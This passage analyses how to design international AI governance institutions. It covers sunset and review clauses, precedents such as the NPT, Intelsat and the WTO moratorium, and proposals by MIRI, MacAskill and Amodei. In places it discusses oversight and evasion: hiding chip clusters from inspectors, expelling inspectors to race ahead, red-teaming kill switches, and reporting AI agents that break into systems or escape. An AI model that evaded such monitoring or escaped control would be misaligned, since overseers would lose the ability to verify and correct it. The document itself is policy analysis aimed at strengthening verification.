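If a model reaches 34 hours while the inspectors are still failing their test, the members could postpone the duties, as the EU did. A safer rule would make new runs above the line wait until the agency is ready. The wait would cost developers money, as a penalty default should. By the same arithmetic as before, a company with 2 billion dollars' worth of chips idle for six months would lose about 250 million dollars, so it would have a good reason to lend the agency engineers. But a government that wanted to delay a rival's laboratory would have a reason to keep the agency unready. The treaty could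 therefore limit the wait to six months, after which licences would start with whatever inspectors the agency had.

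## Writing sunset and review clauses

Once licences are in force, members will eventually want to know whether to keep them. The founders can prepare for this with a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless members renew it, or a *review clause*, which makes members re-examine the rule on a set date but leaves it in force. If the members meet in 2035 and can't agree on anything, developers will need no licence in 2036 under a sunset clause but will still need one under a review clause.

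A sunset or review date in a treaty guarantees at most that delegates will meet. Somebody also has to collect evidence from the start and publish it early enough for governments to read it, and the members need a procedure for turning it into a decision. The Montreal Protocol's reviews, with their expert panels and votes, had all of this. Many American states had much less for their sunset laws, under which licensing boards and other agencies would expire every few years unless legislators renewed them. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states copied it. Many legislatures didn't have the staff to evaluate so many agencies, and several states later repealed or suspended their laws. Texas still uses its law. A commission with its own staff evaluates the agencies and publishes its findings, and the state has closed about forty of them, mostly minor ones.

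### Koremenos's model

Most international agreements have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, reports that in her random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, over 80 per cent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones last for a limited time. This is surprising if governments sign treaties to limit their own future choices.

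Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) argues that governments may want an agreement to expire because they often know roughly how much it will produce but can find out who will get it only by trying. In her example, two equally strong states invest the same amount in joint research that will earn 25 billion dollars, and each expects 12.5 billion. If companies in the first state earn 20 billion and companies in the second earn 5 billion, a permanent agreement leaves the second state to accept this or break its word. If the agreement expires, the two can sign a new one in which the first state pays more of the costs. Both states would want this arrangement at the start, when neither knows which will gain more, provided that they dislike risk and renegotiating isn't too expensive.

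It is hard to tell the agreement's effects apart from everything else that happens, which Koremenos calls noise. If a state's national income is 50 billion dollars higher than expected, the cause might be the research or a good harvest. Harvests average out over the years, but if income varies by about 50 billion a year for unrelated reasons, it would take around 400 years of national accounts to detect a steady gain of 5 billion with the usual 95 per cent confidence. The companies' own sales records might show the gain in the first year, so the choice of measure matters far more than the length of the term.

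The model predicts that states will be more likely to limit an agreement's duration and renegotiate it when they are more uncertain about who will gain, and less likely when there is more noise. It also predicts that, if they do renegotiate, they should wait longer first when there is more noise. Koremenos illustrates the first prediction with a simulation in which each state has an income of 20 and expects to gain 4 from the agreement, but the split may shift by 2 in either direction. When the chance of a shift is 60 per cent, a permanent agreement is slightly better. As the chance approaches 100 per cent, renegotiation becomes better. The difference between the two is tiny compared with the gain from having either one. An end date is therefore most useful when a state would not sign without one.

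Koremenos later tested the argument statistically in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) and found that states use limited durations more often when they are more uncertain about the future. This is decent evidence about why treaties have end dates, but it doesn't show that states learned much before those dates or that the second agreement was better than the first.

The model also assumes that states know every possible outcome and agree on the probabilities. In a reply to a larger project on treaty design, reprinted beside the model in *International Law and International Relations*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt objects that this approach reduces uncertainty to risk. His objection is strong in the case of the licensing agency, where people can't agree on the probabilities. Ignorance is probably another reason to want a way out, but a drafter can no longer use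 the model to decide when to schedule it.

For the agency, Koremenos's question about who gains is still easier to answer than whether catastrophes have become rarer. Within three years, members could see how long applicants from each country wait for a decision, whose secrets have leaked, and which companies have given up on large runs.

### Twenty-five years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Koremenos's main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970. The five states that already had nuclear weapons promised to share civilian nuclear technology, to negotiate about disarmament and not to pass their weapons on. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. As late as 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last forever, but West Germany and Italy refused.

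Koremenos traces the disagreement to what each side could lose. The worst likely outcome for a nuclear power was that its weapons would turn out to be useless. A state without nuclear weapons might renounce them for good, only for a neighbour outside the treaty to build some. Non-nuclear states also didn't know whether inspections would disrupt their power stations or whether they would fall behind in nuclear technology. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, told the negotiators that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". He proposed a fixed term that would renew itself for every state that didn't give notice. Supporters of an unlimited treaty replied that if everyone knew when it would end, states would feel pressure to have weapons ready by that date.

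The compromise was a term of 25 years, followed by a conference that would decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text gave the conference no option to end the treaty at once. Members also held a review conference every five years.

Some of the learning that Koremenos describes is easy to document. In 1980 the treaty's members couldn't agree on a final document because they disagreed about technology and disarmament. In 1985 an American official reported that all of his government's extra funding for technical assistance, 111 projects worth more than 4.5 million dollars, had gone to developing countries that belonged to the treaty. Italy had worried that the treaty would make European unification impossible, but by 1995 that fear looked groundless. Nearly every delegation arrived at the 1995 conference in favour of an extension,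 and the members made the treaty permanent.

Koremenos calls this agreement powerful evidence of learning, but the end of the Cold War could also explain it, as could the treaty's membership. States that expected to lose from the treaty could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, and *Networked Nonproliferation* notes that states facing more severe threats have been less likely to sign. So the governments that voted in 1995 were mostly ones that the treaty suited. They had learned who gained from it, but they still had to guess how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without it. In 1968 the US Atomic Energy Commission had foreseen as many as 28 nuclear powers, but nobody can test whether that would have happened without the treaty.

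The states without nuclear weapons also gave up some leverage by making the treaty permanent. According to Koremenos, Canada prevailed by arguing that a permanent treaty would hold the nuclear powers permanently accountable for disarmament. In 1995 the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and the goal of completing a test ban by 1996. Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but it is still not in force. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued. If it had needed renewal in 2015, the nuclear powers would have had a reason to offer more, although the treaty might also have lapsed.

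### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, started with an agreement that everyone meant to replace. In 1964 nobody had operated a commercial communications satellite in high orbit, so governments had to guess how well one would work and how many people would pay to use it. The American company Comsat, which Congress had set up for the purpose, held 61 per cent of the investment and the votes, and managed the system. Its share would shrink as more countries joined, but could not fall below half.

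Intelsat's interim agreement included a timetable for its own replacement. Its committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and members aimed to have the new agreement in force by the start of 1970. The interim agreement would stay in force until the new one took effect.

The conference opened in February 1969 and took more than two years. Governments signed the permanent agreements in August 1971, which took effect in February 1973. No member could now cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. Every government got one vote in a new assembly, and an international staff gradually took over management from Comsat.

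By then the members knew that the satellites worked and earned money, and that American firms were winning most of the contracts, so Koremenos's model fits quite well. Her assumption of constant bargaining power is a simplification, though. The United States had been almost indispensable in 1964, but by 1971 the system depended much more on other countries' telephone traffic.

Intelsat's deadline passed three years before the new agreement took effect, but telephone service continued because the old agreement stayed in force. This gave Comsat less reason to hurry, since the old terms favoured it. Intelsat's members could wait because a bad satellite agreement mostly cost money, which may not be true of the Intelsat for AI that some people now propose.

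### The trade moratorium that lapsed in 2026

In 1998 the WTO's members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films. They meant this moratorium to be temporary and renewed it roughly every two years. They also set up a work programme to examine electronic commerce, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* describes.

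After almost three decades, members still disagreed about what the WTO's moratorium on e-commerce tariffs cost, although its short term, regular renewals and programme to gather evidence seemed well suited to learning. TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium* reports that a 2019 paper from the UN's trade and development body put the potential loss for developing countries at 10 billion dollars in 2017. An OECD study found that value-added taxes on imported digital services could largely make up for any loss. Members never settled what counts as an electronic transmission. They also had no agreed measure of the loss, so they negotiated over the same estimates at each renewal.

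At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States first asked for a permanent moratorium, while Brazil wanted to extend it only until the next conference, about two years later. According to the U.S. Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members agreed to an extension until the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. *WTO MC14*, from the Indian magazine Down To Earth, puts more of the blame on the United States for refusing to settle for a short extension. The United States and Brazil had both proposed some extension, but the WTO decides by consensus, so the moratorium lapsed at the end of the month.

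Little happened at first, because the fallback was mild. The lapse doesn't impose any duties and only leaves each country free to decide whether to charge them (Channels TV, *WTO Meeting Ends Without Fresh Agreement On E-Commerce Tariff Exemptions*, 2026). A group of 66 members then adopted its own agreement on electronic commerce (Global Trade Review, *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*). By July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan were questioning that agreement's status in the WTO, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*, a 2026 post on the Trade β Blog. A later meeting of the WTO's General Council also ended without a decision on the moratorium (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

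If the licensing agency's treaty lapsed in the same way, some of its members might also continue it among themselves. But if only 20 states licensed training runs, developers would move those runs to other countries, whereas an agreement not to tax downloads still makes them cheaper for citizens of the 20 states that keep it.

### What a review is worth

Koremenos's model keeps the total gain fixed, but she notes that states would have another reason to limit the term if the gain could turn out to be negative. That reason matters more for the agency. Suppose its founders think it has a 60 per cent chance of doing good worth 10 units a year and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm worth 12 units a year, perhaps because the permanent members capture it. On average it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 units a year, so adopting it permanently is worth 12 units over ten years.

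Now add a review at the end of the third year. It reaches the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, whether the agency is good or harmful, and the members close the agency if the verdict is bad. The ten years then add up as follows:

- The first three years: 3 × 1.2 = 3.6
- A good agency that members keep for seven more years: 0.6 × 0.8 × 70 = 33.6
- A harmful agency that members keep by mistake: 0.4 × 0.2 × (−84) = −6.7

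The total value is 30.5, about two and a half times that of permanent adoption. The review sometimes leads to closing a good agency, which loses 8.4 on average, but closing harmful ones saves 26.9.

| Arrangement | Value over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent adoption without a review | 12 |
| Review that is always right | 45.6 |
| Review that is right 80 per cent of the time | 30.5 |
| The same review, but members ignore it four times in five and the agency continues | 15.7 |
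| The same review, but members fail to act four times in five and the agency lapses | 9.0 |

If the review is right a share *a* of the time, the total is 75.6*a* − 30, which exceeds 12 only when *a* is above 0.556. Below that accuracy, members who acted on the review would do worse than if they had never held it, even if it cost nothing.

A badly designed review could fail to meet even this low standard. If members close the agency only when a catastrophe happens in the first three years, they would almost always keep it, whether it works or not, because the earlier rates are only 0.1 per cent a year if it works and 1 per cent if it fails. The total would then be 12.9. To approach 80 per cent, reviewers need evidence that differs a lot between good and harmful agencies, such as the results of planted runs, or a comparison of how quickly companies from permanent members and other countries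 get their licences.

Waiting improves the evidence but leaves a harmful agency running longer. A review after five years that was right 90 per cent of the time would be worth 30.6, about the same as the earlier review. So waiting two more years is worthwhile only if it raises the review's accuracy by about ten percentage points. If AI changes so quickly that evidence from the first year is useless by the fifth, the extra wait may not raise accuracy at all.

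The last two rows of the table compare the clauses when members usually fail to act. With a review clause, the agency continues and is worth 15.7. With a sunset clause, it ends, good or bad, and is worth 9.0, which is less than permanent adoption without a review. The sunset clause is worth more than 15.7 only if the approaching deadline makes members act on the findings at least 45 per cent of the time. Deadlines focus attention, but the WTO's members had one every two years and still did not save the moratorium.

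### When exit isn't free

These totals assume that members can close the agency at no cost and that the *fallback*, the situation after a rule expires and nothing replaces it, is worth zero. Neither assumption is likely to be true.

After a bad verdict, the chance that the agency is harmful is 73 per cent, because some good agencies also get bad verdicts. Keeping it would then be worth about −6 a year on average, so closing it makes sense only if the fallback is better than that. Closing may also carry a one-time cost, such as compensation for staff and for companies that relied on the agency's licences. If that cost exceeds 42, which is seven years at 6 a year, members should keep the agency despite the bad verdict.

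The fallback could easily be worse than never having founded the agency. Members might have repealed national rules that the agency made unnecessary, and they would need years to replace them. If the council had been refusing the largest runs, developers would also have accumulated chips and better methods that they couldn't fully use. Suppose each company's computing power doubles every year and the computation needed for a given ability halves. If the rules lapsed after five years, a company and its rivals could each immediately start a run 32 × 32, or about 1,000 times, as large in effective terms as any they could have managed at the beginning.

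Governments would also know the expiry date in advance. Supporters of a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty worried about this, and the danger is greater for AI because nobody wants to be the last to start building. A government that expects the treaty to lapse in 2035 has a reason to build data centres in 2033 and to hide some of them in 2034. Its rivals will notice the building and may decide that the treaty is already dead. The treaty could then lose most of its force before the members who had planned to renew it can do so.

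A fallback can also be better than the starting point. The inspectors would still know how to inspect, and governments would still have lists of each other's large data centres. Drafters can strengthen this effect by putting a sunset on the power to refuse licences and only a review clause on the register and the inspections. If the licensing power lapsed, governments would still see who was starting a large run, so they would be less tempted to start one in a panic.

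### Commitment and bargaining

An end date makes people invest less in making a rule work. Suppose a member could spend 100 million dollars on a laboratory for testing models, which would be worth 15 million a year for ten years while licensing continues. If licensing is permanent, the laboratory is worth 150 million. If licensing expires after three years with an even chance of renewal, the laboratory is worth 45 million plus half of 105 million, or 97.5 million, so a careful finance minister won't build it. If many members decide this way, their doubts about renewal will cause the agency to test models badly, and the reviewers' reports of bad testing will then justify those doubts. The founders can avoid this by paying for the laboratories jointly and promising in advance that members will keep them.

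Renewal also gives bargaining power to every member whose consent is necessary. A government that is happy with the agency can still threaten to block its renewal to get a better seat or cheaper chips. Even without such threats, unanimity is risky in a large group. If each of the 60 members independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45 per cent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's majority rule avoided this problem in 1995, unlike the WTO's consensus rule.

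Bargaining power can also change a lot between the first agreement and the second. Koremenos acknowledges that renegotiation is less valuable to cautious states if the winners from the first agreement return stronger. At Intelsat the change helped the weaker members, but with AI it could help the stronger ones. If one country's companies were two years ahead by the renewal date, it could demand terms that nobody would have accepted at the founding. Small states without AI companies may therefore prefer permanent rules about fair treatment, such as the right to appeal, and a sunset only for the threshold and the licensing power.

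### An agency too strong to close

The agency might also stay open after the members vote to close it, or nobody might dare to propose a vote. By the renewal date, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests, the agency would have a large staff, and both they and the companies it licensed would want to keep it. It would also know more than any member about what happens in the world's data centres. If it published a frightening report a month before the vote, the members would have trouble judging whether the report was true.

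A sunset clause helps against this because the agency's opponents only have to block its renewal, not win a vote to end it. But its supporters will organise earlier, and delegates may come to renew it routinely without reading the evaluation. In the calculation above, the share of reviews that members ignore therefore probably rises with the agency's age. A first review after three years may be worth much more than a second after ten, even if the second has far better evidence.

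The founders can make it harder for members to renew the agency as a matter of routine by giving the evaluation to people whose jobs don't depend on the result, and by holding back part of the agency's budget until members have voted on the evaluators' report. They can also let members renew only parts of the agency, because members who have to keep all of it or none will tolerate a lot of favouritism to keep the inspections.

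### A draft for the licensing agency

Putting these points together, the founders might write something like this:

1. The register of large runs and the inspections have no end date, and members review them every three years.
2. The power to refuse licences expires six years after the first licence.
3. In the fifth year, a panel from states without permanent seats publishes its findings on planted runs, waiting times by country, leaks and costs. The agency must have collected the data from the first day, in a form fixed in the treaty.
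4. All 60 members vote within six months of the report. Two thirds of them can renew the power for up to six years, with or without changes.
5. If the vote fails, licences continue for 18 months, but only for runs more than ten times larger than the threshold. Members can use that time to negotiate, and a refusal during it needs the approval of an outside judge.

The fifth rule provides continuity, as Intelsat did, but limits it so that those who like the old terms can't delay forever. There is still an abrupt change after 18 months, though a smaller one. The fourth rule lets 21 governments end licensing, so the five permanent members need 16 others to join them to do so.

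A large state can always try to leave instead of waiting for the vote. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states presumably can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, and *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains that the legal excuses for breaking a treaty are narrow. These rules wouldn't stop a government that thought its survival was at stake, so the founders gain little by omitting a withdrawal clause and more by including one that requires notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, which is enough time to call a meeting but probably not enough for the other members to prepare their own precautions. A year would be better, with inspections continuing until the last day, because a government that plans to race would then have to let its rivals watch it prepare or break the treaty openly.

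## Applying the steps to current proposals for international AI governance

Several published plans need the same kind of defence as the invented licensing agency. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement to stop the most advanced AI development everywhere. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has sketched an international project to build advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to start by placing outside evaluators in AI companies and work up to global cooperation.

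A delegate can ask the same questions about each proposal. What does it promise, which of those promises could a trial check, and what pilots, stages and end dates does it include? She should also ask who outside the institution would supply evidence, and how the designers deal with effects they can't foresee.

### An agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the licensing agency's threshold and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, before it could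 start. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, though people could keep using existing models.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Other states could join and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them to the council. Members could use sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including states that never joined. An earlier draft had a central international authority do most of the checking. The current draft leaves it mainly to the major powers and their intelligence agencies, which is probably more realistic but gives everyone else less evidence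 to judge by.

The best argument for the draft is that nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues think a much smaller risk would justify a halt, since no industry regulator would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments could also lift a halt later and resume development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up the benefits of better AI and the American lead, and that it would leak some secrets and give authoritarian governments some new tools.

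The value of this bargain depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose the halt would cut that likelihood by half. Under the rule used for the licensing agency, the chance that the agreement itself causes an equal disaster would then have to stay below 5 per cent if the chance of catastrophe without the halt is 10 per cent, and below one in 20,000 if it is one in 10,000. An agreement that permits strikes on data centres in nuclear-armed states would probably exceed the second limit.

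Testers could start with the search for hidden chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a hidden site, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster of the permitted size wouldn't help a cheat much. But investigators would have to find clusters that are only slightly larger, and the satellite search that Koopmanschap and Barten describe missed sites of up to about 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would also rely on sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. A government could test these methods by buying 30 clusters of 32 chips through ordinary dealers, for about 30 million dollars, hiding them in offices and universities, and counting how many its own investigators find.

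The research ban is harder to test and matters just as much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued despite the ban, a model that would take 16 chips five years to train at the start would take them about 67 days by the first review conference, three years later. The draft relies partly on interviews with researchers, and probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills. Interviewers could practise on 200 paid volunteers, 20 of whom secretly work on a mock forbidden topic, but this would be a poor test of whether they could catch scientists whose government has ordered them to lie.

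The draft does contain a better source of evidence. A technical body may test the models that developers train within the limits. If the ban works, the best model trained with 10^23 operations should be about as good in the third year as in the first. If it fails, that model should get much better, and the testers would notice within a year or two. The body doesn't have to publish these results, but members would learn more if it did so every year. At present, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days if either founder refuses to confirm it. The treaty could instead lower a limit when the tests show that small models have improved, and keep it down unless both founders object.

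Some critics think countries outside the agreement would race ahead. MIRI's team replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services can detect and deter such projects without worldwide membership. This is fairly convincing for the next few years, because so few firms make the chips. It becomes less convincing if the computation these projects need keeps falling, because more actors could then break the rules, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

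A government inside the agreement may be the bigger danger. If it expelled the inspectors from a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in 29 days. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. In Gan's model, even matching safety research that each country can verify extends a pause only to month 25.5, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The comparison isn't exact, because Gan's countries can secretly use their growing stock of computers, while the draft would track every new chip, though each chip would still be on some government's territory.

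Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling the chips and factories would give other countries a decade or more to respond to a breakout, but they decided against it to preserve the safe uses of AI. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, locks that need approval from several countries, and data centres in third countries, but leave all three out of the draft. These are good candidates for pilots. A red team could start attacking prototype switches and locks now, long before any country signs an agreement.

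In the paper, Scher and colleagues describe six stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then tell each other about their data centres and large training runs, and then negotiate limits while testing ways to check what chips are doing. The full agreement would follow, then a long period of safety research, and finally superintelligence. The paper sets no conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so the two governments could exchange information for ten years without finding out whether they were ready for the next step. The conditions for ending the halt are also vague. They might include a safety field with "a years-long track record" and an expert consensus, but the paper doesn't say who would judge whether they had been met. Some critics consider the lack of an exit plan a main fault of the agreement.

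The agreement has no end date. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, and a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Having no end date is a sensible default for a halt, because a sudden lapse would release all the accumulated chips at once. But any amendment needs the consent of both founders, so either could keep a restriction that had turned out to be pointless. The treaty could instead have each item on the list of forbidden research topics expire after three years unless renewed, and keep the chip limits permanent.

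Scher and colleagues are more open about unknown effects than most drafters. They write that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that precedents show only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work. They therefore set the limits low. In the version a conference published in July 2026, they still say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

### A shared project modelled on Intelsat

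In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) looks for a way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a race and without handing one country control of the world. In the version on Forethought's website, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he writes that most of the gains come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote according to their shares, with 52 per cent for the United States. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control over its chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

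Supporters can say that a monopoly could slow down at the most dangerous moment, since no rival would overtake it. They also think that Washington might accept the terms. In its series on the plan, Forethought proposes that the other members share the cost and have real influence over only a few decisions, while the Americans handle daily management. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat also began with an American majority, under an agreement that its members meant to replace.

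A reader can check part of this design without a trial. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States wins every decision that needs a simple majority, so the protection against an American dictatorship depends on which decisions need a larger one. Even a good list of those decisions may not be enough if American soldiers guard the data centres. It is harder to judge whether the project would have a monopoly. China would not be among the founders, and if it kept its own programme going, the project would be competing in the race it was supposed to end. A small version of the project couldn't test this, because Beijing would have little reason to react to it.

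One reader's comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* raises what may be the most serious practical objection. The reader suspects that a multilateral project could hardly keep its technology from spreading, and that this could be enough to defeat the proposal. If ten members each hold a full copy of the weights, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 26 per cent a year. If the project instead splits the weights so that a thief needs pieces from three members, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the risk with a single owner. But the chips that run the model have to combine the pieces, so a thief would target those chips. Testers could compare the two arrangements by paying a team well to try to steal a worthless model.

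Scher and colleagues' deeper objection to joint projects is that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, whoever builds it. But one of their possible conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project, so a joint project could follow the halt. Others would rather let private companies build AGI and spread their shares among many countries, which would require fewer new institutions if AGI arrives soon.

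MacAskill describes his note as work in progress on a topic he doesn't plan to pursue, and says he isn't confident in all of it, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking a schedule. He does want the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. A drafter could act on that by writing an interim agreement with a fixed end date, which Intelsat's agreement lacked.

The project could also learn from its own forecasts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. Nobody could verify those estimates, but the team could also predict things that happen within weeks, such as whether the next model will break into a test network. If it gives 40 of these predictions an 80 per cent chance each, about 32 should come true. If only 20 do,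 the members would have a good reason not to train a larger model until they understood why.

### Amodei's three steps

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that outside evaluators first work inside AI companies, that the industry then coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries finally cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it.

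The strongest argument for this order is that the first step needs no treaty and could produce evidence for the other two. Evaluators inside a company can test a model before release and see whether managers overrule the safety staff. If slow institutions are the main problem, it makes sense to start with companies that can act within weeks.

Scher and colleagues replied to this kind of plan before Amodei wrote his. They argue that AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that developers have to stop before they train such a model. Evaluators who watch for warning signs may see them too late. They could still find ordinary failures, such as a badly sealed test environment, but a lack of warnings from them shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. A sceptic could add that a slower race might protect Anthropic's position as one of the leaders.

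A company could test its evaluators by planting 30 breaches of its own safety policy, as the licensing agency would plant unlicensed runs. Only a dispute in which the company had a lot to lose could show whether it would stop when the evaluators objected. The first companies to volunteer are probably those that mind evaluators least.

Coordinating the pace of AI development is harder still. If each of six companies has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, and they decide independently, the chance that all six do is 53 per cent. Competition law may also prevent coordination, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. It would help to set a condition that must be met before coordination starts. For example, evaluators might first have to work inside five of the six companies for half a year and find at least 28 of the 30 planted breaches.

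We would learn more from the first step if the companies chose at random when evaluators arrive. If they plan ten large training runs in a year, they could randomly pick five for evaluators to attend from the start, and bring evaluators into the other five only before release. Ten runs are too few to compare accident rates, but enough to show which kinds of problems evaluators notice only when they see the whole process.

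### What the White House Accord has produced

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary one-page document. Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the text says these measures could later become law.

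The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. This greatly affects what anyone can learn from an audit. Suppose a company with bad controls can choose among five auditors, each with a 20 per cent chance of passing it. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one would pass it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

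As far as public reports show, the Accord had produced promises but no published audits by the start of December. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Super Intelligence Force, a separate body that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

The Accord could still become a useful pilot at little cost. If the six companies had the same two auditors run the same tests on each of them, the results would show how often auditors disagree and which controls fail most often. A legislature that later wanted to make the measures law would then know which of them had detected any problems.

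### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In its announcement, the White House gave no start date for the channel and didn't say which incidents would justify using it. In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

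The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Press accounts of the summit mention no joint model test, list of incidents or opening date for the channel.

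These results resemble parts of the first two stages in Scher and colleagues' scenario, which include a joint declaration and secure communication between officials. Those stages also call for promises not to start AI cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, yearly confidential reports on data centres, and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments have announced none of these measures. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

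Even a modest channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents can produce evidence. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would meet the threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital.

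Officials could find out how much they disagree about which incidents to report by each marking the same 50 invented incidents as "report" or "don't report" and comparing the answers. They could also send each other practice warnings at random times and record how long each takes to reach someone with authority. Neither exercise requires revealing secrets, though good results wouldn't show that Beijing or Washington would report a real, embarrassing escape.

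### Scientific panels as outside evidence

In the plans above, the evidence comes mainly from the participants or people they have let in. Two scientific bodies are more independent. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year the panel summarises existing research that is relevant to policy, without recommending policies. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss AI. Its meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

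The other, older body is the group of about a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that writes the International AI Safety Report. The report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The first edition describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to the problem of justifying an untested institution. Governments may adopt measures that turn out to be useless if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for better evidence.

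Both groups mostly summarise what others have published. They have no right to enter a data centre or test an unreleased model, so they can't tell a delegate whether an inspector missed anything. But they could answer some of the public questions the three plans depend on, such as how much computation a given ability requires this year. That would give MIRI's proposed technical body a figure to compare with its own. They could also judge whether a gate has been passed, if the drafters wrote the measure, because a panel that isn't allowed to recommend policy can still report whether inspectors found 28 of 30 runs.

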